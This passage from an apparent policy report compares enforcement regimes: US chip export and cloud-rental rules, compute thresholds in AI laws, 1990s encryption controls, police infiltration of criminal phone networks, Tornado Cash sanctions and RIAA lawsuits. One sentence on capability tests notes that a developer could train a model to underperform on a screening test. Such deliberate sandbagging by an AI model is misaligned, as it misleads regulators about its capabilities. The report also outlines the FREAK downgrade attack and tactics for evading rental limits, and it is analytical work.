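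Neither study of scientists can detect deterrence. If a biologist read about Chen, gave up an undisclosed second post in Wuhan and lost the laboratory that came with it, that would look the same in the data of Jia and colleagues as the loss of an innocent collaboration. Deterrence could account for some of the decline, but probably not much. If the NIH had found only one case of hidden support in ten, the true number would be about 2,100, or 6 per cent of the scientists with China ties. To produce the whole 10 per cent loss, each of those 2,100 would have had to lose about four-fifths of their citations while nobody else lost any.

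### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee listed re-establishing the China Initiative among the aims of its Justice Department spending bill. The committee approved the package 34 to 28 that September. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the committee, defended the provision as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. Lawmakers removed the language before final passage, after 82 groups backed a letter opposing it.

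Lawyers for Chinese scientists think the China Initiative has returned without the name. Seth (2026), in *'China Initiative 2.0'*, reported that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told a panel in June of a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Agents had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped others at the border, but most of the investigations had not led to charges. Seth also reported that Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died at the University of Michigan in March, shortly after federal officers questioned him.

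One lawyer's caseload cannot show how many investigations there are nationally, or how many began with good evidence. Prosecutors have obtained few indictments, perhaps because they are applying stricter tests before they charge anyone, as Olsen promised in 2022, or because the evidence is weak or the cases are recent.

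## Licences for rented computing power and large training runs

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent the H100s they were barred from buying. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, traces this to January 2009, when BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network, a view it confirmed in 2014. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore send its code and data to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, train a model on the chips there and download the finished weights, paying ordinary rent instead of black-market prices for smuggled chips.

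Large Chinese companies used this freedom. SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip-industry newsletter, wrote that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to GPUs abroad through cloud companies. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Chinese firms used offshore rentals to reach more than 2,300 banned Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing. BIS issued its own rule ten months later and said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

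### What the November rule covers

The rule covers rentals indirectly, by regulating chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

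"Significant" means above the limit of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The limit equals about 95 standard eight-chip servers. The count covers one data centre or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as one. Wiley refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to power supplied to "companies". If all such customers count together, 30 small Chinese firms renting 30 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, though none of them comes near it alone.

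The licence requirement also applies after the chips are first sold, so a data centre that later exceeds the limit needs a licence even if it bought its chips second-hand. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In May, BIS had told honest operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they already had. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so an operator may have to defend a contract it signed in good faith.

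The rule requires operators and exporters to look for Chinese ownership beyond what the licence test covers. A Singapore start-up with a Chinese investor holding 10 per cent does not have a Chinese parent, but its supplier still has to check its ownership. Export law also treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. A competent front company can pass these checks with genuine incorporation papers and a nominee owner, while an honest start-up with a complicated list of investors may take longer to clear.

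BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it considers that software that picks the next video or product does not pose the same security threat. The exemption spares a great deal of ordinary business, but the chips that rank videos can be used at other times to train a language model. A data centre landlord that supplies only power and cooling sees electricity use and network traffic, which are uncertain evidence of what the chips are doing, so it will often have to rely on what the customer tells it.

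### An American cloud, a Malaysian data centre and a university

The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The table shows how the two requirements combine in Malaysia.

| | Installing new H100s in Malaysia | Supplying 800 H100s to a Chinese-owned customer |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | No licence, but the exporter files reports | Licence |
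| Malaysian data centre | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian university | Licence, even for one server | Unlikely to arise |

The American company can keep building in Johor. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the filings are monthly, a small task for a firm with a compliance department. Being based in the US does not exempt the company from the limit on Chinese customers, and its size may make it more likely to exceed that limit. If it rents 300 H100s to Chinese firms at each of three linked sites, the total is 900 and it needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest.

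Suppose the Malaysian data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Singapore company whose parent is in Hangzhou. The data centre can apply for a licence, drop the customer, or cut the contract to 759 chips to get under the limit. If it cuts the contract, the customer may rent the other 41 from an unconnected data centre nearby. Any H100s the Malaysian data centre buys later also need a licence, even if it never serves a Chinese customer again.

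The university could rent 500 H100s from the American company's site in Johor without anyone applying for a licence. A Chinese doctoral student who logs in does not count towards the limit, because this control depends on where a company has its headquarters, whereas the deemed-export rules depend on a person's citizenship. But a supplier must apply for a licence to sell the university a single server of eight H100s, worth about $200,000. At $10,000, the paperwork adds 5 per cent to the cost of that server and 0.02 per cent to the cost of a $50 million order. Some suppliers will probably decline the small order. The rule therefore gives small Malaysian buyers a reason to rent from American firms.

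By early December the rule was little more than two weeks old and had led to caution and costs, but no punishments. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that, two days after BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which gives their governments a reason to help enforce the rule. When BIS put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List on 24 November, Malaysia had its investment agency tell data centres not to host them. One of the six, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

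Malaysia has 117 data centres, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026), and data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A Johor property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had not pulled out but that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former project manager based in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". Some of that loss would be deterrence, because the rule is meant to stop the planned customers. The rest would fall on Malaysian builders, power suppliers and staff. The new rule is only part of the cause, however. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced doubts about financing and returns.

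A data-centre operator in Johor is a better target for enforcement than the Chinese laboratory it serves. BIS can seldom punish the laboratory, but the operator needs a new generation of chips every year or two, and few companies make them. Chinese and Turkish banks were in a similar position when they pulled back from Russian trade because they needed access to dollars.

### Two earlier plans

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have collected and checked names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reported any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have covered free trials, so a student in Nairobi testing a server for an afternoon would have had to prove her identity. An intelligence service could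 have supplied a real company's papers. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal.

The plan would have covered a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, which the November rule seems to leave out because those chips were never exported and BIS wrote the new control for data centres overseas. Customer checks have instead come through individual licences. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, Chinese buyers of approved chips must screen their own users to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely.

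The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, limited how much buyers could purchase instead of checking who they were. It left about 18 close allies largely free to buy, continued to bar arms-embargoed countries and capped sales to most of the rest of the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this an admission of the practical limits of enforcement. Nobody could police every data centre, so the rule aimed to reduce the spare computing power that might end up in China. It would have burdened lawful buyers in more than 100 countries, but it exempted orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s. The White House expected most orders to fall below that line, especially those from universities and hospitals.

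BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. It kept the part that extends American jurisdiction worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that part, a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia might fall outside US law. As BIS describes the new rule, the exclusion for the five countries it covers depends on where the buyer is headquartered and makes no allowance for small orders. On that description, the Malaysian university with its one server would have been better off under the abandoned rule.

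### Laws that count training operations

A second set of rules is based on how much computation was used to train a model, regardless of where the chips are. In all three main laws, duties begin at a compute threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Second test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents |
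| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The European Commission can add smaller models, and a developer can contest its inclusion | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents, protect the weights |

A developer can estimate its total from its hardware:

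operations = chips × operations per second × efficiency × seconds

Efficiency is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Take a well-equipped hobbyist with eight H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, running for 30 days at 40 per cent efficiency:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8 × 10^21

The threshold of 10^26 is about 12,000 times higher. The hobbyist would have to run the machine for 1,000 years to reach it. A developer who wants to finish sooner needs many more chips. The next table gives figures for a 90-day run at the same efficiency, assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

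| Operations | H100s needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $139 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 320 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 | 32 | $139,000 |

Hobbyists, nearly all university groups and most start-ups do not spend $139 million on a training run, so the American laws do not affect them. The few companies in scope know that they are, because nobody spends that much by accident. These thresholds are unusual among the controls in this report because they burden almost nobody outside the intended group.

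SB 53 counts a model's original training together with later modifications, so on one reading a hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded 10^26-operation model, meaning trains it a little further, has made a frontier model too. The revenue test would still exempt the hobbyist from the heavier duties and the fines, which apply to large developers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would take the eight H100s about 33 years.

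### How a capable model can fall below the threshold

A model's capability depends on more than computation, so a threshold high enough to exempt hobbyists can also exempt a leading model. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. A year later, better methods let it train an equally capable model with 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A newcomer that used the better methods from the start would have an equally capable model but would not be covered by the American laws.

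The original company would probably remain covered in California, because one model above the state's threshold of 10^26 operations makes it a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to models below that threshold. The EU's lower threshold would cover models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

Regulators can seldom measure a training run from outside, so they depend on the developer's own count, which gives a developer that wants to stay just under the threshold some freedom over what to include. The Commission's guidelines deal with one gap by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A company that distils a rival's model does only a small part of the computation behind it, which is one reason the copy may fall below a threshold that the original exceeded.

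The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in rent, so a threshold at that level would still exclude hobbyists. A threshold of 10^24 would cover start-ups and national research laboratories, and one of 10^23 would cover a group using 32 chips for three months. The hobbyist's eight H100s would reach 10^23 in about a year. The Commission already uses 10^23 as a rough sign that a model is "general-purpose", which brings lighter duties such as documentation. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later, so legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold towards people with ordinary budgets.

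A revenue test can still distinguish large developers from small ones when new models need less computation. Anthropic earns far more than $500 million a year, and a two-person start-up does not. But both American laws apply the revenue test on top of the compute threshold, so it can only remove companies from scope. Used alone, it would cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarkets. It would also miss laboratories that sell nothing and are funded by investors or a government, including some of the developers that worry officials most. A test based on annual spending on AI development would catch these laboratories if they published honest accounts.

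Capability tests address the concern most directly, since they measure whether a model can, for example, find and exploit software flaws. But they can be run only once the model exists, and someone has to decide which of the thousands of models released each year to test. If a thorough evaluation costs $500,000, it adds less than half of 1 per cent to the cost of a $139 million training run but more than triples the cost of a $139,000 one. Regulators could use a low compute threshold to select models for a cheap first test and reserve the expensive evaluation for those that do well on it. A small developer would then pay little unless its model proved dangerous, though a developer could train a model to do badly on the first test.

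### Splitting an order

Both kinds of limit give customers a reason to divide their work. A Chinese laboratory would need 43 unconnected data centres, each under the rental limit of 760 H100s, to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, and five to reach 10^25 in the same time. A single data centre just under the limit could pass 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in about 13 months without a licence.

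Splitting a large training run between cities slows it down, because the chips exchange results constantly and ordinary internet links are slow. If the laboratory connects the sites well enough to train one model across them, they may count together as "linked data centres". But generating synthetic data, testing small variants of a model and answering users' requests all run well on separate machines, as does much of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks many times. A laboratory could do this work on rented machines in scattered locations and keep its best domestic chips for the stage that needs them close together.

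Each of the five data centres would see one customer below the limit and might not know about the other four. American banking law addresses a similar tactic by making it an offence to split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, and banks report suspicious patterns to a central office that can combine the reports. Cloud companies have no such office. Creating one would mean collecting data on every customer above some size, and the threshold would determine who bears the burden. A threshold of 100 H100s, which would rent for about $144,000 a month at $2 per chip per hour, would exclude hobbyists and most university groups. A laboratory could still rent 99 chips at a time, but to assemble 3,200 it would need 33 accounts, each with its own plausible owner, bank account and business.

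## Encryption: export rules, developers and criminal phone networks

In the 1990s, American export rules for encryption depended on the length of the key. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a million keys a second needs about 13 days to try every 40-bit key and roughly 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key.

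Strong encryption then counted as a munition, and the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products only with 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Americans could legally use stronger encryption at home. In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a spare key.

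### Three authors of code

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypts messages far more strongly than the export rules allowed. Someone posted it in June 1991 on Usenet, an early network of public discussion groups. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, and he faced a possible sentence of 51 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. He said other people had put the program online. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). One prosecutor cautioned the public against concluding that the internet was now free for export, in a remark to The Wall Street Journal that McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list.

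By then people had copied PGP around the world. The investigation kept Zimmermann in uncertainty for about three years and left other programmers unsure whether posting software online counted as exporting it. A rule that unclear probably does more to deter someone with a job and a reputation to lose than to deter a foreign spy.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, ran into the export rules by asking about them. In June 1992 he sent the State Department the code for an encryption method he called Snuffle, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He later sued, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on speech before publication, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003). That September the court withdrew the opinion so that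 a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists a further complaint from January 2002, almost ten years after he first wrote to the government.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials decided in 1997 that four of the five programs he submitted fell under export controls, and the rules treated posting them online as an export. He could send a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code abroad without a licence, but not an electronic copy of the same code, even though a foreign engineer could have typed it in from the page. The appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but accepted that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection. It sent the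 case back to the lower court because the government had just relaxed the rules.

None of the three received a penalty, but the rules burdened them. The government considered Bernstein's and Junger's code only because they had submitted it. Their cases are well known because they sued, whereas a student who read the rules and never published would have left no record.

### Could foreigners buy strong encryption elsewhere?

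*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) lists 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a December 1997 survey found. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES, the 56-bit American standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that opposed the export controls, paid for part of the research. According to an official advisory committee quoted in the report, the German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, took half of the European internet-banking market, and then sold the same customers other software.

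In 2016, governments were considering whether to make companies build "back doors" into their products for the police. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, counted 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free. They argued that capable criminals would switch to a foreign product, so a back-door law would mainly affect people who had no reason to switch.

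A count of products shows that a determined buyer could find an alternative, but not how many did or whether the alternative worked. Schneier and colleagues compared quality mostly from marketing materials. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets. Customers could not tell how strong a product's encryption was, so they sometimes chose a foreign product over an American one that only appeared weaker.

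The 1996 study also reported that the controls may have discouraged American producers from improving the security of general-purpose software. This was arguably the policy's main success. Manufacturers said that separate versions for home and abroad were impractical, and most people use whatever their software does by default. Weak defaults greatly help an agency that collects foreign messages in bulk, because careless officials and criminals use them too. Schneier and colleagues reply that careless criminals would get caught anyway through their other mistakes. That may be true of people the police are already following, but an intelligence agency is often looking for people it has never heard of.

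The US government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the government considered sponsors of terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the government kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries. The controls now depended more on the customer than on key length, and they no longer covered most ordinary buyers.

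### A weakness that outlived the rule

The 1990s export rules left a weakness in the software that protects web traffic. Its designers had included an "export-grade" option with 512-bit keys for customers abroad. These keys work differently from the 40-bit kind, and 512 bits is weak for them. Many website operators left the option on long after the law stopped requiring it.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example on a café's wireless network, and rewrites the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The website then sends a weak key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the key although they had never requested one. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking a website's key at about $100.

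Scans by the University of Michigan (2015) found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were at risk on the day of the announcement. A week later the share had fallen to 6.5 per cent, but the US Senate and Securities and Exchange Commission websites were among those still exposed.

A related attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. These sites used a large prime number to agree a key with each visitor, and about 92 per cent of them used one of the same two 512-bit primes. After a week of computing on one prime, the researchers could break any later connection that used it in about 70 seconds.

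These figures measure exposure rather than theft, and nobody knows how often criminals or spies used the flaws. Website operators and programmers share the blame for leaving the weak option in place, but it existed because of the export rules. It put at risk people who had broken no rule, many of them Americans whom the controls were supposed to protect. Nobody could have measured this burden in 2000, when the government relaxed the policy.

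### Phones made for criminals

Twenty years later, European police found a much more selective way to read encrypted messages. EncroChat sold modified phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for six months of service. Signal and WhatsApp offered privacy for free, so the price alone attracted customers with an unusual need for secrecy. French police found the company's servers in northern France, and in April 2020 they began sending the phones software that copied messages. The company noticed in June and warned its users.

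Police reached two other networks, Sky ECC and Anom, by different means. Belgian, Dutch and French investigators broke into the messages passing through Sky ECC's servers. The FBI ran Anom itself. After American agents closed an earlier supplier of secure phones in 2018, a developer who was building a replacement agreed to work for the bureau. The police secretly received a copy of every Anom message.

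| Service | Reach of the operation | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| EncroChat, 2020 | Phones of 32,477 of 66,134 registered users, in 122 countries | 6,558 arrests, prison terms totalling 7,134 years and nearly €900 million seized or frozen by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC, to March 2021 | Messages of about 70,000 of 170,000 users | More than 100 people convicted in one Brussels trial in October 2024 |
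| Anom, 2019 to 2021 | About 12,000 devices | More than 800 arrests and 8 tonnes of cocaine seized by June 2021 |

The EncroChat user numbers come from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The EncroChat results and Sky ECC user numbers come from Europol, the EU's police agency, and the Anom figures come from Europol and the FBI. These authorities have an interest in reporting good results, and the arrest figures may include people who never owned one of the phones.

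Infiltrating a criminal phone network singles out criminals better than banning strong encryption does, because they make up most of the network's customers. The automated filter in the earlier example flagged mostly lawful users because malicious ones were so rare. If 90 per cent of a phone network's users are criminals, an officer who suspected all of them would be right nine times out of ten. The officer can also read what each person wrote, and so doesn't need to infer guilt from owning the phone. A ban on strong encryption burdens every lawful user, while criminals can still find a product that doesn't comply.

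Closing one network also helped investigators by driving criminals to another. After police closed Sky ECC in March 2021, criminals looking for a safer supplier moved to Anom, which belonged to the police. The number of active Anom users rose from about 3,000 to nearly 9,000, according to an FBI affidavit. That tactic may be hard to repeat, because by 2024 Europol was describing a more fragmented market, in which criminals spread their messages across many smaller services and ordinary apps.

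Most of those caught were not leaders. Europol classed 197 of the 6,558 people arrested over EncroChat, or 3 per cent, as high-value targets. The category is narrow, and a network of couriers and dealers has few leaders. The operations still reached organised crime on a far larger scale than the 1990s controls did.

Defence lawyers object that the police collected the messages of everyone on the network without evidence against any individual. France classified its technique as a defence secret, so defendants elsewhere could not examine how the police had obtained the messages or whether the copies were complete. French police invited users who had acted in good faith to apply to have their data deleted, but this did little to protect a lawyer or journalist whose messages officers had already copied.

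Courts have mostly allowed the evidence. In 2021 the English Court of Appeal held that the French software had taken EncroChat messages from storage on the phones. English law would generally have excluded the messages if the software had intercepted them in transmission. The EU Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that a prosecutor could request data another member state already held, without a judge's approval, if national law would allow this in a similar domestic case. But it added that a criminal court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to strongly influence the verdict. This limits how secret a state can keep its methods if it wants the evidence to lead to convictions elsewhere.

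### Tornado Cash

Payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see what they receive and spend. Tornado Cash lets users hide the link between their addresses. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), in a pool with other people's deposits, and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have each put 1 ETH into the pool, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. The pools run on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically. Nobody, including the developers, has been able to alter these contracts since 2020.

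In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, barring Americans from using it. Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper* reports that the Treasury accused it of laundering $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea. The analysis firm Elliptic could link about $1.5 billion of the money sent through Tornado Cash to crime. Much of the rest may have belonged to people who wanted privacy.

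*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity on the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash before and after the US announced sanctions on it. Weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses also dropped and stayed low. The official website went offline, and some large cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions with the mixer's pools, so casual users lost the easiest ways to use the service.

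Yet the total held rose above its earlier level in every pool except the largest, which took deposits of 100 ETH. The study could not identify who stayed, because Ethereum addresses don't show nationality. Foreigners outside American jurisdiction could often keep using the service lawfully. Many of the Americans who left had presumably been using it legally. This report counts them as deterred, because using the service had become an offence, but most of them were giving up financial privacy.

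The departure of ordinary users probably made laundering harder too, because lawful deposits provide cover for stolen ones. The 100 ETH pool matters most to someone who has stolen a large sum, because hiding $100 million through the 1 ETH pool would have taken more than 50,000 deposits at 2022 prices. A sanction that drives away ordinary users can therefore make a tool less useful to criminals, though it also harms those users.

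Most builders, the specialist firms that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks, at first continued to include Tornado Cash transactions. After a court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, several large builders stopped. Brownworth and colleagues found that two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. Because such blocks earned lower fees, the researchers attribute the builders' persistence to conviction rather than profit. Enforcers could therefore put pressure on a few firms in a supposedly decentralised system, much as they could on the banks that handled Russia's trade.

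North Korea's hackers adapted more easily than ordinary users. They moved to a rival service called Sinbad, then returned to Tornado Cash after American and European authorities shut Sinbad down in November 2023. United Nations sanctions monitors found that the hackers had laundered $147.5 million through Tornado Cash in March 2024, Reuters reported. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI, and moved much of it through services that swap one cryptocurrency for another. The sanctions may have slowed the hackers and cost them fees, but the people responsible remained out of reach in North Korea.

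A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority in sanctioning Tornado Cash, because smart contracts that nobody can alter are not "property" it can sanction. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

In 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the Tornado Cash developers, of a charge related to unlicensed money transmission, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), the judge has set a retrial for 26 April 2027 while she considers his request for an acquittal. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, notes that the existing conviction carries up to five years in prison.

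Prosecutors alleged that Storm and his partners ran the website, profited from the service and knew that North Korean hackers were using it. If so, Storm could choose each day whether to keep running it. Zimmermann had no such choice, and maintained that he had not even posted his program. Storm's supporters argue that he could not alter or stop the contracts, and warn that a conviction would expose any programmer whose code a stranger misuses to prosecution. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that one prosecutor implied that people whose money mixed with criminal funds might also be liable, which would include ordinary depositors.

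A developer's legal risk depends heavily on where he lives, as the cases of Storm's partners show. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison in May 2024, while Roman Semenov, whom American prosecutors charged alongside Storm, remained at large. Courts have had less difficulty with cases against people who operate such services themselves. An American appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a Bitcoin mixing service, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

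### What carries over to AI

Encryption needs no scarce hardware. PGP ran on a home computer and anyone could copy it, whereas a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips. Those chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so the surveys of foreign encryption products are weak evidence of whether chip controls can work. They are more relevant to published model weights, which people can copy as easily as PGP.

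Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, is the nearest AI equivalent of a 40-bit encryption key. A weakened chip is a more lasting restriction than a weakened key, because users can strengthen encryption with little extra computation. Running the DES cipher three times with two different keys triples the sender's work, but an attacker who tries every key has about 72 quadrillion times as many to get through. Three slow chips do at most three times the work of one, and the buyer has to pay for all three and their electricity. A weakened chip is also less deceptive, because buyers can measure its speed, while users often could not tell that their encryption was weak.

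Infiltration could also work against chip smuggling, where a few brokers serve buyers who want secrecy. Investigators could take over a broker's business or run their own to learn who places orders. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. But the Anom arrests depended on police in more than a dozen countries being willing to act on the messages. Chinese police have no reason to arrest a laboratory's purchasing manager, so a sting would mostly catch the sellers and freight agents whom prosecutors already reach.

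The method suits general AI services much less well, because criminals are probably a very small share of their customers. If police copied every conversation, nearly everyone affected would be a lawful user.

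## Online piracy: lawsuits, warning letters and site closures

Copyright owners face millions of casual violators, which enforcers of chip controls rarely do. In 2006 about 15 million American households downloaded files through peer-to-peer networks, on which users copy files directly from one another's computers. Copyright owners and governments have sued these users, sent them warnings, made them easier to identify and closed the services they relied on. Economists have measured what happened after each of these measures.

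### Suing the users

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the big record labels, sued 261 people for sharing songs. Its investigators used the same file-sharing software as everyone else, searched for its members' recordings and noted the internet address of each computer offering them. They then got the account holder's name from the internet provider. EFF (2008), a digital-rights group that opposed the campaign, counted at least 30,000 people whom the industry had sued, settled with or threatened within five years. Most of the people sued settled for between $3,000 and $11,000.

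That is about 6,000 people a year out of 15 million households, an annual risk of 0.04 per cent. The expected penalty for an average household was therefore between $1.20 and $4.40 a year, about the price of a few songs on iTunes. People who offered thousands of files ran a higher risk because the RIAA looked for uploaders.

A few defendants refused to settle and lost far more. In 2007 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a mother of two in Minnesota, to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. After two retrials with even larger awards, an appeals court restored the original sum in 2012. In 2009 a jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a graduate student in Boston, to pay $675,000 for 30 songs. Even if every defendant had owed $222,000, the expected penalty for a file sharer would have been about $89 a year. The awards ruined individuals but didn't make other file sharers more likely to be sued, and the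 likelihood of a penalty deters people more than its size.

The RIAA also sued people who had shared nothing. It accused Sarah Ward, a grandmother who owned a Macintosh, of downloading rap through a program that ran only on Windows. It sued Gertrude Walton of West Virginia several months after her death. An RIAA spokesperson defended the approach by comparing it to driftnet fishing, which sometimes catches a dolphin. Courts dismissed these suits or the RIAA withdrew them, but fighting one usually cost more than settling, so some innocent people presumably paid. The total of 30,000 therefore includes an unknown number of people who had shared nothing.

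### How heavy and light sharers responded

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked what people shared on Kazaa, then the most popular network, from March 2003 to March 2004. Copyright Evidence's *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)* puts the sample at 2,056 of the 6,000 most active users. Most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90 per cent, according to the conclusions quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012). Most lighter sharers cut theirs to about a third of the earlier number.

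Heavy sharers on Kazaa were not sophisticated violators, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier model, in which casual violators give up and committed ones carry on. Anyone could see the songs in a shared folder, and the people with the most songs were the most likely to receive a summons. They could protect themselves by closing the folder and still continue downloading. The study measured sharing, so it cannot show how many did this, and it could not rule out that some had moved to other networks. Plenty of music remained available on Kazaa throughout.

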